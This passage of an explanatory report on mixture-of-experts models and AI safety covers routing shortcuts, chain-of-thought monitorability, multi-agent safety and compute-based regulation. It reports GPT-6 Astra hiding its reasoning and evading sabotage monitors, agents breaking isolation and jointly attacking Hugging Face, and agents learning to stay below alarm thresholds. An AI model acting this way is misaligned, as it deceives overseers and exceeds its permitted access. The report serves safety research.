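When the original routing is restored, ordinary training loses between half and three quarters of its improvement. But the comparison is biased towards the remedy, because the remedy keeps the routing close to the original. Ordinary training shifted the routing five to nine times as far, so restoring the original routing was a much bigger disturbance.

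Two experiments that changed parameters instead of routing are more convincing. When Liang and colleagues restored the selected experts' old parameters, the share of harmless responses fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Doing the same to an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 0.92. Copying the retrained experts into the original model raised the share from 0.10 to 0.74.

The evidence that these experts are few is weaker. Liang and colleagues describe them as 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, but their analysis of OLMoE counts 234 to 265 experts, all in the first six of its 16 layers. Those six layers have only 384 experts, so the method selected at least 60% of them. Average scores were similar in every layer, but the method selected experts from the early layers because their scores varied more between batches. The experts' location may therefore reflect the selection method more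 than where the model's safety behaviour resides.

The remedy also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Qwen3-30B-A3B originally refused 5% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and 24% after training on all three sets of reworded requests. Ordinary training raised the rate to between 50% and 97%. The shortcut appeared in all three models tested, but the largest had only 47 billion parameters. Developers of larger models could look for it by restoring the old routing, which needs no further training. In DeepSeek-V4, the shortcut can't occur in the first three layers, where a fixed formula assigns the experts, but it could in the others.

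### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model's answer to the same prompt often varies with the other requests on the server, even when a tester switches off random sampling so that the model always writes the most probable token.

A mixture-of-experts model might answer the same test prompt differently on a quiet server and a busy one. One cause is the limit on each expert's load, because the other text in the batch affects which tokens a full expert drops. Most large models no longer drop tokens, but their answers can still vary because of rounding.

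Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes research from the start-up Thinking Machines, according to which services give inconsistent answers mainly because server load, and hence batch size, varies.

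In a dense network, a tiny rounding difference usually stays tiny unless two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, but in a mixture of experts, the router can magnify it by changing which experts run. Suppose a layer runs two experts per token, and the top three scores are 2.0000 for expert 1, 1.0002 for expert 2 and 1.0001 for expert 3. The layer runs experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If rounding lowers expert 2's score by 0.0002, expert 3 replaces it and supplies 27% of the mixture.

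The effect is small if experts 2 and 3 have similar outputs. Otherwise, later routers receive a noticeably different vector and may also select different experts. Kimi K3 selects a set of experts about 90,000 times in a 1,000-token answer. If one selection in 10,000 were close enough to flip, the answer would contain about nine such selections. Once a flip changes one written token, the rest of the answer can diverge, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

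*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article by Morph, which sells a code-editing model, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. With batch-invariant software, which gives the same result for an input whatever else is in the batch, all the outputs matched. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%.

DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant software for V4 and says it slows the model very little. The main difficulty was that chips often save time by splitting one long sum among several processing units, which changes the order of addition. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two programs for computing attention. The first processes each text within a single unit. The second splits a text among several units when some would otherwise be idle, but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. DeepSeek also made training reproducible, partly by fixing the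 order in which results from different chips are added to each expert's update, so engineers can repeat a run exactly to look for the cause if the loss jumps.

Reproducibility helps developers diagnose rare failures, but it doesn't reduce the number of samples a safety test needs to measure how often they occur. If a model fails on average once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 10,000 independent attempts has a 37% chance of finding no failures. A developer needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. OpenAI has added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

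A fully deterministic system with sampling switched off gives the same answer every time it runs the same prompt, so 30,000 runs provide only one useful observation. Testers should vary the prompts and random seeds, and record both so that engineers can reproduce any failure. If the public service isn't batch-invariant, testers also need to test it under realistic load, because a quiet test server may not reproduce the routing that customers get at busy times.

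### Routing during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate the model's attempts with fast inference software and update its parameters with separate training software. For each token, the training algorithm divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote it. If the probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.51, the ratio is 1.02. If the token now goes to different experts and its probability falls to 0.35, the ratio is 0.70. The algorithm can't separate the part of that change caused by learning from the part caused by switching experts.

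*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two sources of this mismatch. The two software systems may choose different experts even with identical parameters, and the router's choices also change as training updates the model. *PR2* (2026) calls this second source router drift.

Alibaba's Qwen team reported in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) that changes in routing can stop reinforcement learning from converging. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, roughly 10% of the experts used for the same text changed after each update. The model selects eight experts per token in each of its 48 layers, so about 38 of the 384 selections would change.

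The team's first remedy was routing replay, which fixes the experts during the update. One version uses the experts that the old parameters choose in the training software, which deals with router drift. The other reuses the experts that ran in the inference software, which deals with both problems. With the experts fixed, the team can train the network much like a dense one.

Replay takes memory, though. Kimi K3 makes about 1.5 million expert selections per 1,000 tokens, so recording a 100,000-token attempt at two bytes per selection would take about 300 megabytes.

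The Qwen team later proposed a method that needs no replay. It calculates one ratio for the whole answer, averaged over its length:

s = (current probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens. If ten tokens in an answer of 1,000 have a ratio of 0.70 and the rest have a ratio of 1, s is 0.996, so a few expert switches have little effect on it. The Qwen team said this fundamentally solved the problem, but several later papers still use replay or try to improve it. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, deliberately varies the choice of experts while the model generates its attempts, then replays the same choices in training so that the model can learn from them.

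Replay can also bias training, according to *Router Drift Control* (2026). Suppose experts 1 and 2 processed a token when the model wrote it, but the current router would choose experts 1 and 3. Replay updates experts 1 and 2 but not expert 3, which would now process that token in use. A reward for refusing a request could therefore change an expert that the model no longer uses on such requests. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. DeepSeek's reproducible software removes differences between the two systems but not router drift, so developers should also test a safety-trained model with its current routing.

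### Why a transformer has to write down long reasoning

Monitoring a model's written reasoning has a better theoretical basis than most safety methods, at least for standard transformers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that these models must write down any chain of reasoning with more steps than their fixed number of layers can perform. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the model can use a result from the last layer in the first layer again only by writing a token and reading it back.

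Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that current frontier models have around 100 layers. If each layer could perform one step, a calculation with 250 steps, each depending on the last, would need at least three passes, and the model would have to write something down after each of the first two. Real layers don't divide reasoning so neatly, but the number of layers still limits how many dependent steps a model can perform in one pass.

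The argument also depends on the text being understandable. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings, but Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. If the text is understandable, an automated monitor can read the reasoning and flag signs of sabotage or deception before the model acts. Researchers can also track whether the text stays useful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to score the text's legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

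Korbak and colleagues warn that a model can still write harmless-looking reasoning while doing the harmful part within its layers, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Models also often write out reasoning that they could have done within their layers, which helps monitors for now, but training could change this. The fixed-depth argument is strongest for harms that need long planning, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer.

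### Which designs weaken the argument

Korbak and colleagues name latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in vectors instead of words, as a threat to monitoring. Their argument can be extended to the other designs by asking how many steps each network can take without writing anything:

| Design | Limit on unwritten reasoning | Fixed-depth argument |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | Number of layers | Holds |
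| Mixture of experts | Number of layers | Holds |
| Compressed or sparse attention | Number of layers | Holds |
| Hybrid with linear attention | Number of layers, plus simple updates from token to token | Mostly holds |
| Diffusion model | Number of layers in each pass | Mostly holds |
| Looped network | Number of layers, counting every repetition | Weakens with each added round |
| Reasoning in vectors, as in Coconut | No fixed limit | Fails |

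A mixture of experts adds no sequential steps because the chosen experts in a layer run in parallel. A developer can therefore improve a model by adding hundreds of experts per layer without giving it more room for unwritten reasoning, which is an advantage over looping.

The two intermediate cases, linear attention and masked diffusion, are less certain. A linear-attention layer updates its state at every token, so a chain of updates can be as long as the text. But each update is simple, and the state can't carry a result from a late layer back to an earlier one. In standard masked diffusion, only the filled-in tokens carry over to the next pass, so long reasoning still has to appear as text. However, the model may fill in its answer before the explanation, so a monitor would need a record of every pass, not just the finished text.

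How much looping weakens the argument depends on how much depth it adds. Geiping's small network can apply 132 layers in one pass, but limited looping in a large model might add no more depth than a few dozen ordinary layers would. Coconut is a more direct problem because it can make several passes in a row without writing a word, feeding a vector from each pass into the next. Researchers may eventually learn to read these vectors, but monitors can't rely on that yet.

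### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of written reasoning

In September 2026, news reports said that OpenAI had used looped layers in part of GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) describes the alarm this caused. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the method and taking it further.

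Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that OpenAI had limited the looping and that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the 250-step example, doubling the depth from 100 to 200 would reduce the number of passes from three to two. The model would still have to write something down, but a monitor would have less to read.

Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test without being caught, it could avoid detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. In most of these tests, OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra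 was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes more detail from the system card. When asked to control reasoning that was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The rise from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that looping isn't the whole explanation, unless OpenAI had already begun to use it.

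The cause of the decline is disputed. OpenAI attributes it to greater intelligence, not to architecture or to training that directly penalised what the model wrote. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, has found that control over written reasoning correlates with the ability to solve problems without it. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the decline is too large for capability to be the only cause. The UK AI Security Institute also estimated that Astra was well above the trend for mathematics without written reasoning, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

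The Astra results support the view that written reasoning was never reliable evidence, but not the conclusion some people draw from it, that losing it would matter little. When OpenAI gave Astra extra mathematics problems to solve secretly, a monitor always found the work, though it was looking specifically for work of that kind. Astra seems to have evaded monitoring mainly on tasks that needed little written reasoning, as the fixed-depth argument predicts. But a model could also write down harmless facts that help a hidden plan without mentioning the plan.

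The commercial pressure to loop more may depend on how much computation looping saves. Kahn cites studies in which looped networks matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation, but in Kirouane's small test, looping saved almost no training time. OpenAI could separate the effect of looping from the effect of capability by training two otherwise identical models, one looped and one not, and comparing how well each solves problems and evades monitors without writing out its reasoning. If the looped model did much better at both, Astra's architecture would be more to blame than OpenAI has said.

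## Whether several limited systems are safer than one general model

Interpretability, safety training and monitoring are ways to make a capable model trustworthy. A developer could instead build many systems that each do a limited job, and combine them when a task needs more than one. If no single system has broad goals or wide access to the world, a fault in one of them should do less damage. Critics doubt that such systems can compete with a general agent, or that a combination of them stays as limited as its parts.

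### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could come to do everything people can do without any one system pursuing broad goals of its own. He called this arrangement comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. Services can call one another, and some build new services. Together they would be as general as any single agent, because they could develop any missing ability.

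Translation is Drexler's main example. A translation system works better with some knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, so a very good one might contain more knowledge than any human has. But its task is still to turn one text into another, and training for quality and efficiency would focus all its computation on that. Drexler's safety argument therefore depends mainly on limiting the task, and it allows a safe service to have broad knowledge.

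Drexler also separated the systems that develop AI from the products they make. A translation service doesn't need the ability to improve itself, so its developers can test a fixed version before release, control what information it receives and restart it from a saved state. Many safety researchers at the time worried about a single agent that would learn, plan, act and modify itself.

Several services might still work together towards a purpose nobody chose. Drexler thought designers could prevent this by making services compete and check one another. Some services would propose answers and others would look for faults, and any one critic could expose a deception. He listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

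| | Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a system that refuses | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless all join |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions visible to all | One-off, with most actions hidden |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared by all | Not shared |

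A service that works as a fixed function, with no memory between tasks, can't negotiate with the others or adapt its behaviour to theirs.

Drexler warned that malicious people could use services, that services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that linked services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

The experts in a mixture of experts are parts of one network, so the design doesn't provide this separation. A developer can't give one expert access to a database and deny it to the rest, or release one expert as a product with a bounded task. Discussing an early mixture of experts from Google, Drexler expected the best divisions between such modules to be soft, because developers would choose them for efficiency and not to restrict any part.

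### The pressure to build agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, argues that agents will outcompete limited systems. It criticizes an older proposal for "tool AIs", which only give information and leave people to approve and carry out every action.

The economic part of the argument is that human checks limit how much a firm gains from a faster AI. If the checks take up half the time of each trading decision, an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. If they take up a tenth, it can increase the speed at most tenfold. As the AI gets faster, the person takes up a growing share of the remaining time, so the firm gains more by removing the person. Gwern also describes chess contests in which people and programs played as teams. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions, and from around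 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the games.

Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to use. An agent can always match a tool by only answering, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument is also about performance, and an agent that could behave like a tool may not do so.

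Gwern's definition of action is also very broad. It includes attention, because the network selects which parts of its input to process. By that standard, Drexler's translator is already somewhat agent-like, though it has no goal beyond the translation. Evidence that this kind of selection improves a model therefore doesn't show that open-ended goals do.

The economic argument is harder to answer, but it affects Drexler less than it affects supporters of pure tools. Drexler accepted agents as services if their tasks were bounded, so his proposal allows an agent that books a flight without asking for approval. The argument threatens his proposal only if keeping tasks bounded is itself expensive.

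Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that weaker services are easier to make safe but harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly between services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Eric Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services for understanding and writing would share that work. Services that all need the same abilities might also be cheaper to build as one system.

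Combining services for new tasks may require an overseer that understands the world broadly and plans over long periods. That overseer could have most of the dangerous properties the design was meant to avoid. Ngo wrote that Drexler would probably divide the overseer into bounded services as well. In that case, the dispute is about how well the divided version would compete.

Ngo also expected firms to remove people who no longer improved decisions. If an AI gives better strategic advice than a chief executive and other AIs carry it out, the firm may eventually connect these AIs and give them a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

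Ngo thought AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He also thought a superintelligence made of services was much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent. His main doubt was whether the safer arrangement would last.

Neither of them anticipated how developers now make specialists. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, says that the report neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Most of the specialists described earlier are adapted copies of such models. A coding assistant made this way has a limited job, but it may still know a lot about medicine or computer security, and a user who gets past its instructions may reach that knowledge. This doesn't refute Drexler's argument, which allows for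 broad knowledge, but it does make the label "specialist" a poor guide to what the network inside a product can do.

### A system that predicts but has no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating knowledge from goals. Its "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train the system to explain human behaviour, whereas current language models learn to imitate it and then often learn to please people. A Scientist AI could be a single, very knowledgeable system, so its safety would not come from dividing up its abilities.

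Predictions can influence events even if the system making them has no goals. A published forecast that a candidate will lose an election may discourage that candidate's voters. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence, so that the system can't make its own forecasts come true.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" proposes three uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists, helping researchers build more advanced AI safely, and acting as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was too high. The limit must account for how often the agent acts, because small risks add up over thousands of actions.

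Bengio and colleagues also expect the Scientist AI to become safer with more computation, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with current models, citing experiments in which deceptive behaviour increased with training compute. Their claim depends on how close a real network gets to that solution and on whether the training works as intended.

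LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, says it aims to separate understanding from any preference about how the world unfolds. It has since published a formal safety case, an argument from stated assumptions that the predictor will not develop hidden goals. LawZero says the case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

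The last exclusion is important because a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A simple program could use the predictor to identify which of 100 business plans is most likely to raise profits, carry out that plan, and repeat the process. The combined system would pursue profit even though the predictor still had no goal. LawZero's research is moving towards agentic extensions, so LawZero will need a separate argument that those systems are safe.

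### General ability spread over many agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind see a risk in Drexler's idea. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of general intelligence. They call this a patchwork AGI.

Their example is a financial report. One agent divides the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts figures from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then assembles the report, which none of the four could have produced alone. Like Belcak and colleagues, Tomašev and colleagues expect the lower cost of specialists to encourage such arrangements.

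A patchwork AGI could be hard to notice. A developer can test a single model for general ability, but a network whose agents belong to different companies may have nobody responsible for testing it. General ability might also develop gradually, with no clear threshold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

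One proposal has four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents trade services, minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation. The market would be separate from the open internet, for example, with controlled channels in and out. Agents would have identities linked to legal owners and might have to deposit money that they would lose if they behaved harmfully. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity when warning signs appeared.

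Tomašev and colleagues argue that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than one AGI, because overseers can regulate visible interactions instead of trying to align an opaque mind. This is plausible for payments, messages and tool requests, which all leave records. But each agent's own reasoning is still opaque, and the records may not reveal coordination. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, by observing market behavior. They also expect advanced agents to learn to stay slightly below any fixed alarm threshold, so they recommend changing thresholds that are hidden from the agents.

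Some features that make a group of AI systems more capable can also make it less safe. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of one base model may work together well because their aims are less likely to conflict. That similarity also makes collusion easier, according to Drexler's list. A company that wants agents to check one another may therefore need to use models with different training and accept some inefficiency. Safe agents could also be slower and more expensive than careless ones, in which case they would lose business unless the market rewarded certified safety.

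The framework is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of its measures are not yet fully developed.

### The agents that were meant to be isolated

An incident in July 2026 is evidence of what can happen when many capable agents run at once. Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 agents joined the attack.

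The incident shows that running separate instances doesn't by itself limit what they can do together. The developer has to enforce the separation, and in this case the barriers meant to isolate them failed. Even if each of 1,200 agents has modest permissions, a company can't assume that the risks they pose are modest and independent.

Drexler's conditions help explain why having many agents didn't prevent the attack. Roughly 500 agents didn't join, but the others could proceed without them. In his design, a single critic with the authority to stop an action could have blocked the attack. We also can't assume that all 500 refused, since some may not have received the messages or may have been busy with other work.

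The incident is much weaker evidence against narrow services, because these agents were not narrow specialists. A translator or an invoice reader would not have had the skills for such an attack. A better test of Drexler's proposal would be to give general agents and bounded services the same chance to communicate in a closed environment, then compare what each group could achieve. If the bounded services also combined their abilities to do something their designers had ruled out, limiting each task would provide much less protection than Drexler hoped.

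### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Bengio and colleagues mention narrowing an AI's knowledge as another way to reduce risk. A developer can do this by removing dangerous material from the training text, so that a general model never learns it. Training the model to refuse instead leaves the knowledge in the network, and someone with the weights can try to undo the refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after training.

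This is a strong result for a method that takes so little computing power. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used to train each model, so an attacker with more text and computing power might still succeed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has more than 200 times as many parameters as these models, and a model of that size may be better at working out missing facts from the harmless text that remains.

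Filtering also doesn't protect against misuse when someone supplies the missing information, because the filtered models could still use dangerous material in their prompts. An agent with a search tool might recover much of what the developer left out, so the developer has to control the tool as well as the training data. Filtering can only remove knowledge that comes from recognisable texts, so it wouldn't reliably remove a general tendency such as deception, which a model can learn from ordinary fiction and history.

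Filtering mistakes also cause problems. Removing too much makes the model less useful to biologists and doctors, and the model may still learn from documents the filter misses. A developer that wants a full version for approved researchers and a restricted one for the public has to train two models.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids training twice by confining chosen knowledge to parameters that the developer can later delete. It multiplies each training adjustment by a mask that depends on the text:

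θ ← θ − η m(x) ∇L(x)

Here θ is the list of parameters, η is the learning rate, and ∇L(x) is the list of slopes that give the direction of adjustment for text x. The mask m(x) has one number per parameter, in the simplest case 0 or 1. Suppose a network has one ordinary parameter and one removable parameter, the slopes for a text on virology are 0.4 and −0.2, and the learning rate is 0.1. Without a mask, training would lower the first parameter by 0.04 and raise the second by 0.02. With a mask of (0, 1), only the removable parameter changes.

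The method can also handle some unlabelled texts. Once the removable parameters are useful for predicting virology, the network also uses them for unlabelled virology texts, so much of what it learns from those texts is stored in the same parameters. Filtering has no comparable way to contain what a model learns from a document the filter misses.

Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version of gradient routing in December 2025. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to a removable part. When some labels were wrong, their method removed that knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than filtering or the earlier version did. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring knowledge removed by a standard method for making a trained model forget.

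But that model was tiny, and removing all of biology is much cruder than removing the small part that is dangerous. Nobody has shown that the method works in a frontier model, where dangerous and useful knowledge may share many parameters. A developer that keeps the full version also has to protect it from theft. FlexOlmo's removable modules and EMO's subject-based experts are related ideas, but neither was built to resist attempts to recover the deleted knowledge.

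### When several models make the same mistake

When millions of people use one general model, they are all exposed to the same mistakes. An error about a drug could affect a hospital, an insurer and a pharmacy at the same time. With separate models, an error in one might stay in one place, and another model might catch it. However, the developer of a single model can correct an error for everyone with one update.

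Several models provide a useful check only if they tend to fail on different cases. If one monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and a second independently misses 10%, 1% get past both. If the second misses half of the actions the first missed, 5% get past both. If the two monitors are copies with the same instructions and information, the second may add almost nothing.

In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes, comparing more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Some of the agreement probably comes from tempting wrong answers that would fool people too. The 60% figure covers only questions that both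 models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a second model would catch the first one's errors.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. But larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Using another supplier's model as a monitor may therefore help less as models improve. A company should measure how often two models fail together before relying on one to check the other.

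Specialists may also share errors more directly, by learning from the same teacher model. Nano-CC, the small coding specialist described earlier, learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A company that trained ten specialists on one teacher's answers could give all ten the teacher's mistakes. Correcting the teacher later wouldn't correct the specialists, so the company would have to find and retrain each one.

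### Testing one system or many combinations

A bounded service is easier to test than a general model because it should receive only certain inputs and produce only certain outputs. Testers can check an invoice reader against thousands of invoices and reject any output that isn't a valid set of figures. They can test a general model on only a small fraction of what people might ask it to do. Drexler also pointed out that developers can reuse a stable component they have already tested, whereas updating a general model can change its behaviour on any task.

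Combining services reduces this advantage. Twenty services can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups of any size. Replacing one service affects 19 of the pairs and half of all groups. The order in which services call one another can also matter, which adds more cases.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. For example, testing OpenAI's agents one at a time could not have revealed the messages between them. The same gap exists when a general model starts several copies of itself. Its developer has to run the same group tests and also test the much wider range of things each copy can do.

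Designers can make the testing manageable by restricting which services may call which. Twenty services have 380 possible one-way connections, but if each may call only two others, testers have at most 40 to check. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar barriers, such as making an agent that runs code go through a monitored gateway to reach a data service. The barriers also have to cover indirect routes, because a service can affect another that it isn't allowed to call by writing to a database or web page that the other reads.

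## How architecture affects rules based on training compute

Testing a frontier model thoroughly takes time and money, so legislators have to decide which developers must do it. The EU, California and New York rely heavily on training compute to decide. A sparse network usually needs less training compute than a dense one of the same quality, so it can stay below a fixed FLOP threshold that the dense one exceeds.

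### The thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps identify which models count as general-purpose. Their providers have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and adopting a copyright policy.

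Legislators set the higher threshold to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The 2026 revision of the Act kept the threshold at 10²⁵, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The article requires the Commission to change the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

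A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission advises it to submit benchmark results and details such as the model's architecture and number of parameters. Safeguards don't help the provider's case, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage a risk, not as evidence that there is none.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers of models above that threshold to publish a transparency report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of some risk assessments.

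New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same definition of a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed both a requirement that the model's compute cost more than $100 million and a clause covering models distilled from frontier models.

Compute appeals to regulators because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Developers can also usually estimate the total before training starts, because they have to reserve processors in advance. A provider that expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing this, which may be before the main run begins and so before the model can be tested on any benchmark. Still, the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

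### How the Commission counts operations

The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, and describes two. The first uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L is the running time in seconds, H is each processor's peak speed and U is the share of that speed achieved. One of the Commission's examples used 370,000 processor-hours, with each processor having a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, this is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

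This method works for any architecture, but a wrong guess for U can distort the result. A developer who assumed 40% for Marin's 535-billion-parameter run, which reached 21.5%, would overstate its compute by 86%.

The other method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For some dense transformers, the Commission simplifies this to 6 × total parameters × training tokens. It gives no equivalent formula for sparse networks, but an expert that the router skips performs no operations, so the general method implies counting active parameters rather than total parameters.

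The short formula also leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. In Kaplan and colleagues' analysis of ordinary transformers, these comparisons increase the rest of the computation by a fraction of roughly n/(12d), where n is the length of the text in tokens and d is the width of the token's vector. With a width of 8,000, they add about 4% for a text of 4,000 tokens, but for a million tokens they take about ten times as much computation as everything else. The Commission's footnote on when to ignore attention compares n/12 with the number of parameters instead of the width. This is probably a slip, since almost any language model would meet that condition even with very long texts.

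Providers also have to adjust the formula for looped networks, which add operations without adding parameters, and for Engram, which does the reverse.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the EU threshold

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. With 49 billion active parameters, its pretraining took roughly:

6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just below the EU threshold. A dense network with all 1.6 trillion parameters active would have needed about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on the same text, which is above both the EU and American thresholds. The table gives the same rough calculation for other models described earlier. The last column shows the compute needed to train a dense network of the same total size.

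| Model | Training tokens | Compute from active parameters (FLOP) | Compute if dense (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33T | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32T | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 18T | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 22T | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²⁵ |

These estimates omit attention and everything after pretraining, so they don't establish any model's legal status. For V4-Pro, the omitted compute could easily be enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only 3% above the estimate. The Commission permits an error much larger than 3%, so a provider could report 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was anywhere from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵.

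### Whether a teacher's compute belongs to the student

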